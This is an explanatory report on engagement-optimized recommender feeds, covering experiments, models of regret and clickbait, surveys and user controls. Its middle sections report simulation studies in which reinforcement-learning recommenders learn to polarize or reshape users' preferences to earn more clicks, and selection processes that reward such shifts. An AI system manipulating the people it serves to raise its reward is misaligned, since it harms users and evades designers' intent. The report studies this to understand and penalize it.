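Averages also conceal harm to small groups. If a ranking lowered the well-being of 2 percent of users by half a standard deviation, a serious loss, and left the other 98 percent unaffected, the average would fall by only 0.02 × 0.5 = 0.01 standard deviations. Researchers would need about 157,000 people in each experimental group to have an 80 percent chance of detecting a difference that small. The largest of the independent experiments had 9,386 people in total. Researchers can study a vulnerable group separately if they know in advance who belongs to it and have enough of those people in the sample. Gauthier and colleagues write that even their 4,965 participants were too few for reliable comparisons between subgroups.

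Recruitment makes this worse, because someone whose use of social media is out of control may be less likely to join such a study or to finish it. Of the 17,095 people who installed the extension, Stray and colleagues' final sample included only the 9,386 who kept it for at least a week and completed at least one survey. The comparison between groups is still fair, since the researchers found no sign that people dropped out of some groups more than others.

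The remaining difficulty is how long experiments need to run. Stray and colleagues argue that users adjust to a new ranking within about three months, so six months should be enough to measure its lasting effect. That may be true of habits such as how often people open an app, but it is less plausible for friendships, political loyalties or a teenager's development. In Facebook's experiment, a lower-quality feed increased activity after one month but reduced it after two years.

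A ranked feed can also keep affecting people for years through the accounts it led them to follow. X ranks its feed by default, and 76 percent of Gauthier and colleagues' participants were already using the ranked feed when the study began. For these participants, researchers could measure only the effect of switching the ranking off, after it had already influenced whom they followed.

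## Why does maximizing engagement drift away from what users want?

The experiments in the previous section measured the effects of changing a feed but don't explain why a system that learns from people's choices would show them things they would rather not see. Researchers have proposed several mechanisms. People act on impulses they later regret, so their behavior is a poor guide to what they want. Creators change what they make to suit the ranking. A system that plans ahead can earn more reward by changing its users. All of these can happen even at a company that wants to please its users.

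### Users who watch more than they want to

Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2022), in *The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want*, compare a platform to the host of a party. A guest eats nearly a whole bowl of potato chips. Judging by the guest's behavior, the host refills the bowl, but the guest may have hoped the host would take it away.

Their model divides each user into an impulsive self and a reflective self. If an item appeals to the impulsive self, the user moves on to the next one without thinking. Only when an item fails to appeal does the reflective self get to decide whether to leave. The reflective self also decides whether to visit the platform in the first place, and Kleinberg and colleagues treat its preferences as the user's real ones. Four quantities describe a session:

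- v, the average value of an item to the reflective self;
- W, the value of whatever the user would otherwise do with the time;
- q, the "span," which is the probability after each item that the reflective self still wants more;
- p, the "moreishness," which is the probability that an item appeals to the impulsive self.

On average the reflective self wants 1/(1−q) items, and each gives it a net gain of v − W. After that the impulsive self continues for another p/(1−p) items on average, each of which costs the user W and gives nothing in return. This leads to two formulas:

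expected session length = 1/(1−q) + p/(1−p)

expected utility = (v−W)/(1−q) − pW/(1−p)

If the expected utility is negative, the reflective self doesn't visit the platform, and both quantities are zero.

Suppose v is 1.5, W is 1 and q is 0.8 (invented numbers), so the user wants five items. The table shows what happens as the platform finds content that is more moreish but has the same value.

| Moreishness (p) | Unwanted items | Session length | User's utility |
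|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 5 | 2.5 |
| 0.50 | 1 | 6 | 1.5 |
| 0.67 | 2 | 7 | 0.5 |
| 0.75 | 3 if the user came | 0 | 0 |

From the first row to the third, sessions get 40 percent longer while the user loses 80 percent of the benefit. In the last row, a visit would have a utility of −0.5, so the user quits. A platform that tracked only session length would see it rise steadily until the user suddenly left, which Kleinberg and colleagues call going "cold turkey." They prove that when only moreishness varies, the setting that maximizes engagement leaves the user with zero utility. In this example, that setting is a p of about 0.71, which gives sessions of 7.5 items.

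The platform cannot detect the problem from session length. If it had kept p at zero and raised the span q to about 0.86, sessions would also have grown to seven items, but the user's utility would have risen to 3.5.

Other evidence supports the model's premise that people often fail to do what they intend. *SwitchTube* (2026) cites a study in which people reconstructed their day and reported failing to resist media, such as television and social media, 76 percent of the time, the highest failure rate of any temptation in the study. Kleinberg and colleagues cite experiments in which people who gave up social media did not appear less happy, and some appeared happier. These studies don't measure p or q for a particular feed, and a platform cannot observe either value directly.

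### When more engagement is good for users

Content that is hard to put down may also be more enjoyable, so moreishness isn't always bad. Suppose the value of an item in the example above rises with its moreishness, so that v = 1.5 + p. Increasing engagement then helps the user at first, raising their utility from 2.5 to a peak of about 4.0 at p = 0.55, where sessions last about six items. Further increases harm the user, and their utility falls to zero at p = 0.87, where sessions last almost 12 items.

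Kleinberg and colleagues prove that when the most engaging content is not the content with the highest utility, there are only two possible reasons. The more engaging content may be more moreish, or it may have a longer span and a lower value, like a long series of instructional videos when a short one would do. The Google engineers who preferred the one-minute bow-tie video were worried about the second. If little of the content is moreish and all of it is about equally valuable, maximizing engagement gives users nearly the best result available.

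In *A Model of Harmful Yet Engaging Content on Social Media*, Beknazar-Yuzbashev, Jiménez-Durán and Stalinski (2024) reach a similar conclusion without assuming a divided self. Users in their model choose how long to stay by weighing the benefit against the value of their time. A platform funded by advertising can still profit from harmful content if it makes another minute more attractive while lowering the user's overall benefit. For example, someone who finds an insulting reply to their post is worse off, but has a new reason to stay and see what others say. A subscription platform would lose from such content because people would pay less to subscribe. The subscription result assumes that the platform's value to each user doesn't depend on how much others use it, which is unrealistic for social media.

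Some of the same researchers tested whether unpleasant content holds people's attention. In *Toxic Content and User Engagement on Social Media*, Beknazar-Yuzbashev, Jiménez-Durán and colleagues used a browser extension to hide toxic content on Facebook, Twitter and YouTube for six weeks. According to ProMarket's *How Toxic Content Drives User Engagement on Social Media* (2025), 742 users took part. Those who saw less toxic content spent less time on the platforms and saw fewer ads. A separate survey experiment suggested that toxicity makes people curious. The effect probably depends on the platform and on what replaces the content, since Stray and colleagues' less divisive rankings slightly increased time spent on X.

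Competition between platforms may not solve the problem either. *Contestability and the Optimal Regulation of Social Media Platforms* (Banchio, Decarolis and colleagues, 2025) presents a model in which some users ignore the effects of harmful content when they choose a platform. In the model, users as a whole are better off when everyone joins the established platform than when some join a new rival.

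Showing people only what is good for them also fails, because they can go elsewhere. Anwar, Dhillon and Schoenebeck (2024), in *Recommendation and Temptation*, give each item an enrichment value, which is what the user gets from it, and a temptation value, which is its immediate appeal. In their model, people choose by a weighted average of the two. For example, a user might put a weight of 0.4 on enrichment and 0.6 on temptation. One of the three researchers once rented *Lawrence of Arabia* on DVD, returned it unwatched four months later, and finally saw it on a 15-hour flight.

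| Option | Enrichment | Temptation | Choice score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Long documentary | 10 | 1 | 4.6 |
| Good comedy | 6 | 6 | 6.0 |
| Gossip clip | 1 | 10 | 6.4 |
| Another app | 2 | 8 | 5.6 |

If the platform recommends only the documentary, the user opens the other app and gets an enrichment of 2. If it recommends only the comedy, the user watches it and gets 6. If it adds the gossip clip to the comedy, the user picks the clip and gets 1. The best recommendation therefore depends on what else the user might choose, and for a student who would otherwise be studying for an exam, it may be best to recommend nothing. Anwar and colleagues tested their method on simulated data and on film ratings from the MovieLens dataset, where it beat methods that ignored temptation, but they did not test it on live users.

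Users could in principle correct the system by refusing tempting items. Shirali (2025), in *The Burden of Interactive Alignment with Inconsistent Preferences*, calculates what that would take. If a tempting item holds a user for 20 minutes and a better one for 5, the platform gets more engagement from the tempting item unless the user refuses it more than three times in four. Each refusal gives up some enjoyment now for better recommendations later, so only users who look far enough ahead find it worthwhile. The others adapt to the algorithm's objective. In Shirali's model, adding a signal that deliberately takes a little effort, such as an extra click, greatly reduces how far ahead users must look.

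### Creators who invest in both quality and clickbait

So far the supply of content has been fixed. Milli and colleagues' model of ranking weights lets creators manipulate users' behavior but not change the value of their items. *Clickbait vs. Quality* (Immorlica, Jagadeesan and Lucier, 2024) lets creators choose how much to invest in quality and how many "gaming tricks," such as clickbait, to use. Both increase engagement, but quality benefits the user and takes more effort to produce than tricks, which annoy the user.

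In the game, all creators choose their content at the same time. Then a user arrives, and the platform recommends the item with the highest engagement score among those the user would accept. A user accepts an item only if it is at least as good as their best alternative, which has a utility of zero. The winning creator earns 1, and every creator pays their production costs whether or not the platform recommends them. An equilibrium is a set of strategies in which no creator can do better by changing only their own.

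Suppose that an item's engagement score is quality + clickbait, that the user's utility is quality − clickbait + 1, and that clickbait takes no effort to add. A creator whose item has a quality of 1 can add 2 units of clickbait before the user refuses it, for a score of 3. With a quality of 3, the creator can add 4 units, for a score of 7. The better item carries more clickbait because users will put up with more of it. In both cases, the clickbait cancels the whole benefit of the quality and leaves the user with zero utility.

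Immorlica and colleagues prove that quality and gaming tricks rise together at equilibrium in the general model as well. They found the same positive correlation in tweets that Milli and colleagues collected for their audit of Twitter. The correlation fits the theory but is a weak test of it, since it could also arise if skilled writers were better at both. A stronger test would change the ranking formula and track what the same creators produced.

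In the model, engagement ranking can also leave users worse off than random recommendations. If the platform in the example picked items at random, creators would gain nothing from quality or clickbait. If they put in neither, the user gets a utility of 1 instead of zero. *Clickbait vs. Quality* proves this result for users who all have the same tolerance for tricks and get some value even from content made without effort. With two kinds of users, engagement ranking can be better or worse than random.

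If a platform makes tricks more expensive, for instance by keeping its ranking formula secret, the average quality of what people watch can fall. One reason is that creators spend only as much as a recommendation is worth to them, so money spent on clickbait leaves less for quality. Once creators have adapted, ranking by engagement can also produce less engagement than ranking by quality would. Ranking by quality is an idealized comparison, since platforms can't always measure quality.

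Immorlica and colleagues assume that users can judge an item before opening it, but the YouTube viewer searching for a boxing match could not. When users can't, creators don't need quality for their clickbait to work, and the correlation between clickbait and quality could disappear.

Good evidence shows that some creators respond to engagement, but little of it concerns quality. Mummalaneni (2026) found that most social media users did not significantly change their behavior when they received more engagement, but some spent much more time on the platform and posted more. A ranking formula could therefore change the supply of content by influencing a minority of users. The Polish party that said it had made its posts more negative after Facebook's 2018 change is closer to the behavior in the model, but that evidence is the party's own account.

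### From the next click to the next visit

A common response to these problems is to have the system look further ahead. A myopic recommender chooses each item for its immediate result, such as a click. A recommender trained by reinforcement learning also counts what happens afterwards. Suppose a user would watch video A for ten minutes and then leave, but would watch video B for six minutes and then stay for another twelve. The myopic recommender shows A. The reinforcement learning recommender, with a discount factor γ of 0.9, values B at 6 + 0.9 × 12 = 16.8 minutes and shows B. That total is the same whether the user stayed because B introduced a new interest or because it was hard to stop.

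YouTube has used reinforcement learning in its live recommender. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) describes an early version, which learned from records of what previous systems had shown. These records are misleading because they contain many more examples of the videos the old system favored. YouTube corrected for this by weighting each record by the probability that the new system would choose the video, divided by the probability that the old one did. If the old system showed a video 1 percent of the time and the new one would show it 4 percent of the time, each record of that video counts four times. In a simulation where the old system had favored the worst items, a learner found the best item only with this correction, but no correction works for a video that the old system never showed.

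This system, like Wu and colleagues' later ranking network, brought only small gains on the live site, changing watch time by less than 1 percent. The tests measured watch time or satisfaction and were not designed to detect changes in users' interests.

Kuaishou, the Chinese short-video company whose 2023 system adjusts ranking weights to bring users back sooner, went further and made return visits the reward. Retention is hard to optimize because a visit tomorrow may have little to do with any one video today. *Modeling User Retention through Generative Flow Networks* (Liu, Xue and colleagues, 2024) treats a user's return as an estimate of their satisfaction at the end of a session, and uses a model to divide the credit among the items they saw.

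Other systems use earlier signals to predict whether a user will return. Pinterest's *Save, Revisit, Retain* (2025) ranks items partly by how likely a user is to save them and come back to them. *Long-term User Engagement Optimization through Model-agnostic Downstream Rewards Learning* (2026) examined users who had been active on at most one day in each of two consecutive weeks. About 4 percent of them then became active on at least three days in each of two weeks. Several shallow forms of engagement seemed to predict this increase, but the relationship reversed after the researchers accounted for how many items each person had seen. Saves and deeper engagement with varied content still predicted it. These signals are better guides to retention, but they don't show that users were glad to spend more time on the platform.

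### What return visits can and cannot correct

Optimizing for engagement over a longer period penalizes some bad content. Clickbait gets clicks at first but disappoints people, and in Facebook's two-year experiment a lower-quality feed eventually reduced activity. A system rewarded for return visits could learn to avoid such content without anyone identifying it.

Optimizing for retention is less effective against moreish content. In Kleinberg and colleagues' model, the user returns as long as a visit is even slightly better than staying away. The platform could raise p to 0.7 in the earlier example, cutting the user's utility from 2.5 to about 0.2, without losing a visit. In practice, the alternatives to visiting are better on some days than on others, so visits would probably start to fall before that point. But retention can stay high while the user loses most of the benefit.

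Even this protection depends on the reflective self deciding whether to visit. *Hesitation and Tolerance in Recommender Systems* (2024) points out that people may return out of habit or compulsion, or because they have no alternative. If someone opens an app automatically whenever they stand in a queue, their visits reveal little about whether they are satisfied, and a system rewarded for retention would get more reward by strengthening the habit.

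*Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (2025) proves that even a small reward for a means to an end can lead a system to neglect the end. In its main example, an agent must pass through an intermediate state to reach a goal, then spend a long time in an ordinary state before it can try again. If the reward function mistakenly gives one-twentieth of the goal's value for each step in the intermediate state, the agent does best by staying there. When the goal is worth 100 points and the wait is 1,000 steps, staying earns 5 points a step, while pursuing the goal earns about 0.1. Return visits to a platform are also a means, because they matter only for what the user gets from them. The example is deliberately extreme, and a platform that rewards visits along with satisfaction would not necessarily behave this way.

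### Systems that gain by changing the user

A system that plans ahead also has an incentive to change its users, which a myopic system lacks. If some users are easier to please than others, the system can get more reward later by making its current users easier to please. Kasirzadeh and Evans (2021) call this user tampering in *User Tampering in Reinforcement Learning Recommender Systems*. By their definition, a system exploits user tampering if its recommendations differ from those it would have learned to make if recommendations had no effect on preferences.

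Kasirzadeh and Evans demonstrated this with simulated users who each received 30 political articles, each from a left-wing, centrist or right-wing source. The system earned a reward for each click. A strongly left-wing user started with a 40 percent chance of clicking on a left-wing article and a 10 percent chance of clicking on each of the other types. The simulation also assumed that seeing articles from the opposing side makes people favor their own side more, based on research by Christopher Bail and colleagues.

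The system learned a three-stage strategy. It first identified which side the user was on, then showed mostly articles from the opposing side, which few users clicked on, and spent the second half of the session showing articles from the user's own side. Suppose, as an invented example, that showing a left-wing user eight right-wing articles raises their chance of clicking on left-wing ones from 40 to 60 percent. The system loses 0.3 expected clicks on each of those eight articles, or 2.4 in total, then gains 0.2 on each of the last 15, or 3 in total. It showed centrist users, whom it could not polarize, what they already liked.

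A much simpler strategy that mostly avoided polarizing users earned similar rewards, yet repeated training runs still produced the polarizing one. The reward function worked as its designers intended, since the clicks were real, but the system earned them by changing the users. Safeguards that stop a system from interfering with its own reward function therefore do not prevent it from polarizing users.

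Carroll, Dragan and colleagues (2022), in *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems*, tried to measure such changes and discourage them. Their simulated users gradually adopt preferences that suit the content they expect to see. Users with certain preferences also behave more predictably, which lets the recommender get more engagement from them. Carroll and colleagues trained three recommenders: one that was myopic, one that planned ahead, and one that planned ahead but was penalized for changing users' preferences. They scored the items users chose against the preferences users had at the time, the preferences they started with, and the preferences they would have developed if they had seen random recommendations.

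| Preferences used for scoring | Myopic | Planning | Planning with penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Actual preferences at the time | 5.71 | 7.49 | 5.28 |
| Initial preferences | 1.99 | −0.08 | 6.21 |
| Preferences after random recommendations | 2.01 | −1.09 | 4.57 |

The planning system did best by the usual measure of engagement, but its users ended up choosing items they would not have valued at the start, or if the system had left their preferences alone. The myopic system also shifted preferences, though by less. The penalty prevented most of the damage, even when the system had to learn about users from records of their choices.

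That protection reduced engagement to about 30 percent below the planning system's level. Carroll and colleagues call the loss slight, but YouTube's engineers once looked for gains as small as 0.2 percent. The penalty also requires someone to decide how preferences ought to develop. Random recommendations are a crude baseline, and users may welcome some of the changes a recommender causes, such as discovering a love of jazz. *Constructive Alignment* (2026) proposes limiting how far and how fast a system may shift preferences compared with a baseline, and acknowledges that the right baseline depends on culture and on a person's stage of development.

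Krueger, Maharaj and Leike (2020), in *Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift*, found that making a recommender myopic, so that it considers only the current step, can fail as a safeguard when a second process selects among recommenders. They began with a simple game in which a learner that cooperates loses half a point now and gains a full point at the next step. Myopic learners should never cooperate, and with ordinary training they almost never did. The researchers then trained many such learners at once and regularly replaced the worst fifth with copies of the best fifth. Many populations learned to cooperate, even though each learner's own training still counted only the current step, because the selection process favored learners that happened to have improved their own future situation.

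A similar effect appeared in a simulated news service. With selection, the recommenders became accurate sooner, but users' interests also changed faster and further. Rotating learners between environments, so that none benefited from changes it had caused, worked in the simple game but not in the news simulation.

Platforms' launch tests are a comparable selection process. A company that keeps whichever formula produces the most active users after two weeks could select formulas that change people's habits, even if the ranking model predicts only the next click. This is an inference from the simulation, and Krueger and colleagues did not test it on a real platform.

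In these three papers, all the evidence for tampering, induced preference shifts and hidden incentives comes from simulations in which the researchers wrote the rules for how users change. Carroll and colleagues also chose a setting where manipulation would be rewarded, and note that this may not be true of real settings. They wrote in 2022 that nobody had yet measured how much manipulative influence on preferences occurs in practice. Gauthier and colleagues' experiment on X showed that a real feed can shift political opinions and change which accounts people follow, but not that the system had learned to do so because it increased engagement.

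Users may also resist a recommender's influence. Mollabagher and Naghizadeh (2025), in *The Feedback Loop Between Recommendation Systems and Reactive Users*, show mathematically that people who are aware of this influence can limit shifts in their opinions by consuming less of what the recommender offers. This result also comes from theory and numerical experiments, and the strategy would not protect people who don't notice the influence.

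### Optimizing an incomplete list

Each mechanism arises because the reward leaves something out, such as regret, the effort creators put into clickbait, or changes in the user. In *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021) study the general question of when optimizing an incomplete list of the things people care about is harmful.

In their model, people care about several attributes of the world and always prefer more of each. Resources are limited, so beyond some point, more of one attribute means less of another. A machine receives a fixed objective that includes only some of the attributes, and it keeps improving its score until it gets as close as possible to the best achievable one. If this process settles on a final state, every attribute the objective omits ends up at its minimum, because the machine can give up any amount above that minimum to improve an attribute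 the objective includes.

The paper's own example is content recommendation. The designer cares equally about ad revenue, engagement quality, content diversity and community well-being, but the objective includes only the first two. Because attention is limited, the squares of the four amounts cannot add up to more than 100. No amount can fall below zero, and the starting values here are invented.

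| Stage | Revenue | Engagement quality | Diversity | Well-being | Machine's objective | Total value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 2 | 2 | 6 | 6 | 4 | 16 |
| Midway | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 | 10 | 20 |
| End | 7.1 | 7.1 | 0 | 0 | 14.1 | 14.1 |

Optimization helps users at first because there is unused attention and the measured attributes start low. Later it harms them, even though the system's objective improves the whole time. A company that judged the objective by its first year could easily conclude that it was working.

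Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's main theorem shows that fully optimizing any incomplete objective can push total value below any level, provided that an omitted attribute can fall far enough. The theorem requires that no attribute can rise or fall without limit while total value stays above a given level, so endless gains in one attribute cannot make up for endless losses in another. Without this condition, some incomplete objectives do not guarantee such a loss.

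Real platforms don't meet all of these assumptions. They optimize only partially, some of what they measure improves along with what they don't measure, and users who become unhappy enough can leave. Leaving protects the user more than it protects other people, who are also harmed by a more hostile public debate and can't avoid it by deleting an app. *The Fault in Our Recommendations* (2024) gives a more optimistic result. In its simplified model, a recommender that takes users' utility into account achieves nearly the best possible utility and engagement at the same time. However, users in that model have consistent preferences.

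Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell also find that people can benefit from an incomplete objective if they change it at regular intervals, according to how resources are currently divided. In the example, the designer would replace revenue with well-being before well-being had fallen far. This supports the outer loop that Silver and Sutton propose, but the person updating the objective has to know which omitted attributes are running low. YouTube and Facebook each took years to make such corrections.

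## Can surveys and user controls correct the objective?

Platforms rely mainly on surveys and user controls to find out what an objective leaves out. User controls are settings and buttons, such as "not interested," that change what a person sees later. Silver and Sutton's outer loop would depend on similar feedback.

The broadest evidence comes from the 2024 workshop paper by Cunningham and colleagues. The 18 participants represented seven large platforms, three universities and an institute, and some had worked at an eighth platform. They debated roughly 20 propositions over eight hours. Co-author Jonathan Stray told Hendrix in *Ranking Content On Signals Other Than User Engagement* (2024) that the discussion was off the record and that the group then published the best public evidence for each proposition. That evidence includes company statements, academic studies and many of the documents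 Frances Haugen disclosed. The paper also includes participants' accounts of their own platforms, but outsiders can't check these because it doesn't name the platforms.

### How accurate are predicted survey answers?

Because so few people answer surveys, the usefulness of surveys depends heavily on how well platforms can predict the missing answers. One platform at the workshop reported that its predictions typically correlated at about 0.2 with people's actual answers, although some models did better.

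A correlation of 0 means the predictions are useless, and 1 means they line up perfectly with the answers. The table shows what different correlations would allow a platform to do, assuming predictions and answers both follow a bell curve.

| Correlation | Share of the variation in answers explained | Chance of picking the better of two posts | Average answer for the top tenth of posts, in standard deviations above the mean |
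|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | 50% | 0 |
| 0.2 | 4% | 56% | 0.35 |
| 0.5 | 25% | 67% | 0.88 |
| 1 | 100% | 100% | 1.75 |

With a correlation of 0.2, a platform that makes 1,000 choices between two posts will pick the better one about 64 more times than it would by chance. Large platforms make billions of such choices, so even a weak model can noticeably improve the average feed. But it can't determine whether a particular person was glad to have seen a particular post. The model may also be somewhat more accurate than 0.2 suggests, because people's answers vary from day to day in ways no model can predict.

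Averaging over many posts only helps if the errors cancel out. Several platforms reported that the same model worked better on some kinds of content than others, such as better on cats than on politics, or better for some users than others. If a model consistently overrates angry political posts, the platform will show too many of them no matter how many choices it makes. The participants' remedy was to collect extra survey answers where the model is weak.

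Answers also depend on how the question is asked. Participants had often found large differences between asking whether a post makes you angry and asking whether it would make people angry. They also had trouble getting answers other than 4 or 5 on a five-point scale. Most posts are "worth your time" in some sense, so that question does little to separate good posts from excellent ones. YouTube once tried to spread the answers out by offering mostly superlatives, from "not good" and "good" up to "absolutely outstanding." Clustering at the top would be especially bad for valued watch time, which counts four and five stars equally. If viewers gave one of those ratings to 95 percent of what they watched, valued watch time would be almost the same as watch time.

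### Tests where the feedback helped

Despite these weaknesses, predicted survey answers have improved feeds. In 2020 Facebook tested a model that predicted whether people would say a political post was worth their time. Adding its predictions to the ranking of political posts reduced views of misinformation by 12 percent in a 15-day test. Facebook did not ask people whether the posts were true, so the result suggests that people, on average, find misinformation less worthwhile than other political content.

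Another Facebook test, from 2022, used negative feedback such as clicks on the small X in the corner of a post. People gave negative reactions only about 0.5 percent as often as positive ones, but staff used them to train a model that estimated the probability of a dislike for every post. With that model in the ranking, three survey measures improved:

- posts being worth people's time, by 3.3 percent;
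- posts helping people understand political issues, by 3.9 percent;
- posts leading to useful political discussions, by 4.3 percent.

The prevalence of inflammatory viral content fell by 8 to 10 percent. This is good evidence that dislikes are informative, because the model learned from clicks and the improvement appeared in surveys. Stray told Hendrix that people use the X button more than other controls because it is on every post, and that it gives platforms a cheap substitute for asking people what they thought.

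Both results come from internal Facebook documents, and Cunningham and colleagues give no margins of error for them. *Towards End-to-End Alignment of User Satisfaction via Questionnaire in Video Recommendation* describes a more recent test on a short-video platform, which covered 5.1 percent of the main traffic for seven days. Predicting questionnaire answers raised reported satisfaction, reduced reported dissatisfaction and increased engagement.

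None of these tests ran long enough to show whether people kept coming back. Several platforms at the workshop said at least one of their survey models correlated with long-term retention, but others did not. Cunningham and colleagues know of no clear public evidence on this question.

The Knight-Georgetown Institute found that companies often use surveys to gauge general sentiment without using them to optimize feeds. Surveys take care to design, the answers are noisy, and frequent questions annoy people. Some companies have found less intrusive ways to ask. Hinge, a dating app, asks users how their dates went, which measures the outcome they came for. Pinterest surveys users about inspiration and personal relevance and uses the answers to evaluate new models before launch.

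### Why overall satisfaction rarely moves

An item-level survey can miss effects that build up over many posts, as when someone enjoys each video in a feed but spends the whole evening watching. User-level surveys, which ask about a person's overall experience, satisfaction or well-being, could in principle detect these effects, but they seldom do. Two platforms at the workshop used satisfaction surveys to evaluate changes, and participants agreed that most ranking changes were too small to show up in them. A 2020 Facebook document described such measures as "often too noisy to give guidance in everyday product decisions."

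For broader outcomes such as well-being and polarization, Cunningham and colleagues conclude that a ranking change typically has an effect below 0.05 standard deviations after one to six months. An effect of 0.05 would move a person from the middle of the population to the 52nd percentile. No individual would notice this, but it could matter a great deal on a platform with a billion users, where about 20 million more people would be above the old midpoint.

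The number of survey answers a company needs in each group to detect an effect of d standard deviations is about

n = 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² ÷ d²

where 1.96 corresponds to the usual 5 percent standard of statistical significance and 0.84 to an 80 percent chance of detecting a real effect. For d = 0.05, this gives 2 × 7.84 ÷ 0.0025, or about 6,300 answers in each group. If 2 percent of people respond, as in Christakopoulou and colleagues' study, the company has to ask about 630,000 people in total. A large platform can afford that for an important decision. But according to the Knight-Georgetown Institute, a single platform may run thousands of short tests a year, and a thousand tests would need 630 million requests. For most decisions, companies therefore fall back on clicks and minutes, which they can measure for everyone.

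By the same arithmetic, an outer loop that relied on one person's feedback would learn slowly. Suppose a user rates an agent once a week, and a change in the reward improves the ratings by 0.05 standard deviations. Detecting that improvement would take about 120 years of ratings before the change and another 120 years after it. If the improvement were ten times as large, it would take 63 weeks on each side. A user can correct a serious and obvious fault much faster by complaining about it. But to detect small faults, a company has to pool feedback from many people, and it is then adjusting the reward for all of them.

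Companies have had more success with narrower questions. Meta's user-level survey measured what share of people had experienced specific problems in the previous week, including bullying, nudity and misinformation. In a 2020 experiment, Instagram found that recent changes had reduced the severity of the bullying users reported but had not made it less common. Hiding the number of likes on posts reduced reports of negative social comparison by 2 percent and had no effect on general well-being. One platform at the workshop summed this up as "a narrow scope works." But a company has to suspect a specific problem before it can ask about it.

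Running many tests can also make changes look better than they are. If a company tests 1,000 changes that have no effect, about 25 will look like significant improvements by chance. Real improvements are also more likely to win if the test happens to overestimate their effect. The Knight-Georgetown Institute describes a partial remedy in which the company chooses the winner with one part of the data and estimates its effect with another.

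### Who uses the controls?

Surveys have low response rates, and although controls are always available, few people use them either. Most platforms at the workshop put the use of controls other than following accounts at under 10 percent of users. On Twitter, between 1 and 10 percent of users had opted out of the ranked feed, according to research published in 2022. One platform found that measures such as making a control more visible could increase participation as much as tenfold.

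Defaults strongly affect what people appear to want. An internal Meta document from 2021, later made public in a Massachusetts lawsuit, compared two default settings for an option to hide like counts. When the counts were visible by default, 0.72 percent of people hid them, but when they were hidden by default, 35 percent left them hidden. A company could cite the first figure to argue that almost nobody wants the feature, or the second to argue that about a third of users do.

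The second figure also implies that about 65 percent of people turned the like counts back on. Many users will therefore change a setting when they notice something they want is missing. They are less likely to look for an improvement they have never tried, which may be why so few opt out of a ranked feed.

Australia is considering a law that would make platforms prompt users to turn ranking off. *Instagram's head says engagement falls by half without the algorithm* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Adam Mosseri, the head of Instagram, objected in September 2026 that engagement can fall by as much as half on a chronological feed and that satisfaction scores drop sharply. Mosseri said brands and publishers overwhelm such a feed. Constantin replies that they post so much because the ranked feed rewarded them for it, and that lower engagement is what the law's supporters want. This answers the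 objection about engagement better than the one about satisfaction. If satisfaction does drop sharply, switching ranking off has a much larger effect than the ranking changes that companies usually test.

The people who do use controls may have aims other than improving their own feeds. A 2019 study cited by Cunningham and colleagues found that some Twitter users reported and dismissed posts to benefit their own accounts or causes. If a platform treats every report as evidence of poor quality, an organized group can push an opponent's posts down for everyone. Platforms have responded by limiting how much any one person's reports count and by giving users trust scores. These defenses are less necessary when a control affects only the user's own feed.

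### Do YouTube's buttons work?

In *Does this button work?*, Mozilla, the nonprofit behind the Firefox browser, reports a 2022 test of YouTube's controls with 22,722 volunteers. The volunteers installed a browser extension that added a "Stop Recommending" button to videos. When a volunteer clicked it, the extension sent YouTube the type of feedback randomly assigned to that volunteer. The researchers then counted how often YouTube recommended videos similar to the rejected ones.

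| Feedback sent to YouTube | Unwanted recommendations prevented |
|---|---|
| Don't recommend channel | 43% |
| Remove from watch history | 29% |
| Dislike | 12% |
| Not interested | 11% |

One participant rejected a video about how eating cookie dough for lunch affected a grandmother's bones. Three months later, YouTube was still recommending medical stories with nearly identical titles.

According to the Washington Examiner's *YouTube ‘dislike’ button rarely shifts recommendations, study finds*, YouTube replied that Mozilla had not considered how YouTube's systems work, and that its controls "do not filter out entire topics or viewpoints" because doing so could create echo chambers. This is a reasonable objection to counting every similar video as a failure. But YouTube also tells people they can manage their recommendations with these buttons, and someone who clicks "not interested" probably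 wants to avoid more than one video.

A more controlled experiment got a very different result for the same button. Liu, Wu and Resnick (2023), in *How to Train Your YouTube Recommender to Avoid Unwanted Videos*, created automated accounts that each watched 40 videos on one topic, such as antitheism or right-wing politics. Each account then repeatedly used a single method to try to remove the topic from its recommendations. Clicking "not interested" worked best, removing 88 percent of the topic's recommendations from the homepage. No method significantly reduced recommendations of the topic in the list beside a playing video.

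The gap between 11 and 88 percent probably has several causes. The automated accounts clicked the button repeatedly on one well-defined topic and did nothing to contradict those clicks. Mozilla's volunteers rejected many kinds of videos while using YouTube normally, and may have kept watching similar ones. The two studies also measured success differently. Together they suggest that the button can work for someone who uses it persistently, but that a few clicks have little effect against a long watch history. At 88 percent, YouTube's controls can come close to filtering a topic out of the homepage, whether or not the company intends them to.

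Liu and colleagues also surveyed 300 adult YouTube users in the United States, and 44 percent did not know that the "not interested" button existed. Among those who did, 83 percent had used it to remove unwanted recommendations, and they rated its effectiveness at 3.4 out of 5. So nearly half of the whole sample had used it at some point, far more than the few percent that platforms report. The platforms were probably counting regular use, and people who answer surveys about YouTube may use the site more than most.

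### Asking for a different feed in plain language

A click on "not interested" doesn't show whether a person dislikes the topic, the creator or the tone. Since late 2025, several platforms have let users describe what they want in words.

YouTube began testing custom feeds in November 2025, and Social Media Today reports that users can now have up to eight. A user might ask for guided meditations under ten minutes, and the results appear in a separate feed beside the normal homepage. YouTube says that a prompt expires after 30 days without use, and that it is monitoring the feature's effect on views, watch time and revenue.

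Instagram launched "Your Algorithm" in December 2025. It shows people the interests that AI has inferred from their activity and lets them remove the wrong ones (Good Morning America, *Instagram gives users control of their algorithms in new feature*, 2025). A reporter who tried it was surprised at how quickly the feed adjusted, but could not ask for fewer ads (Engadget, *Instagram wants you to personalize your Reels algorithm for 2026*). Instagram extended the feature to its main feed in June 2026, but users still could not ask for more posts from the accounts they follow (Bell, *You can personalize your Instagram algorithm now*, 2026). On Threads, Meta's text-based app, people can ask for more or less of a topic by writing a public post that begins "Dear Algo". The request lasts three days (Meta, *Control Your Threads Feed With New Dear Algo Feature*, 2026).

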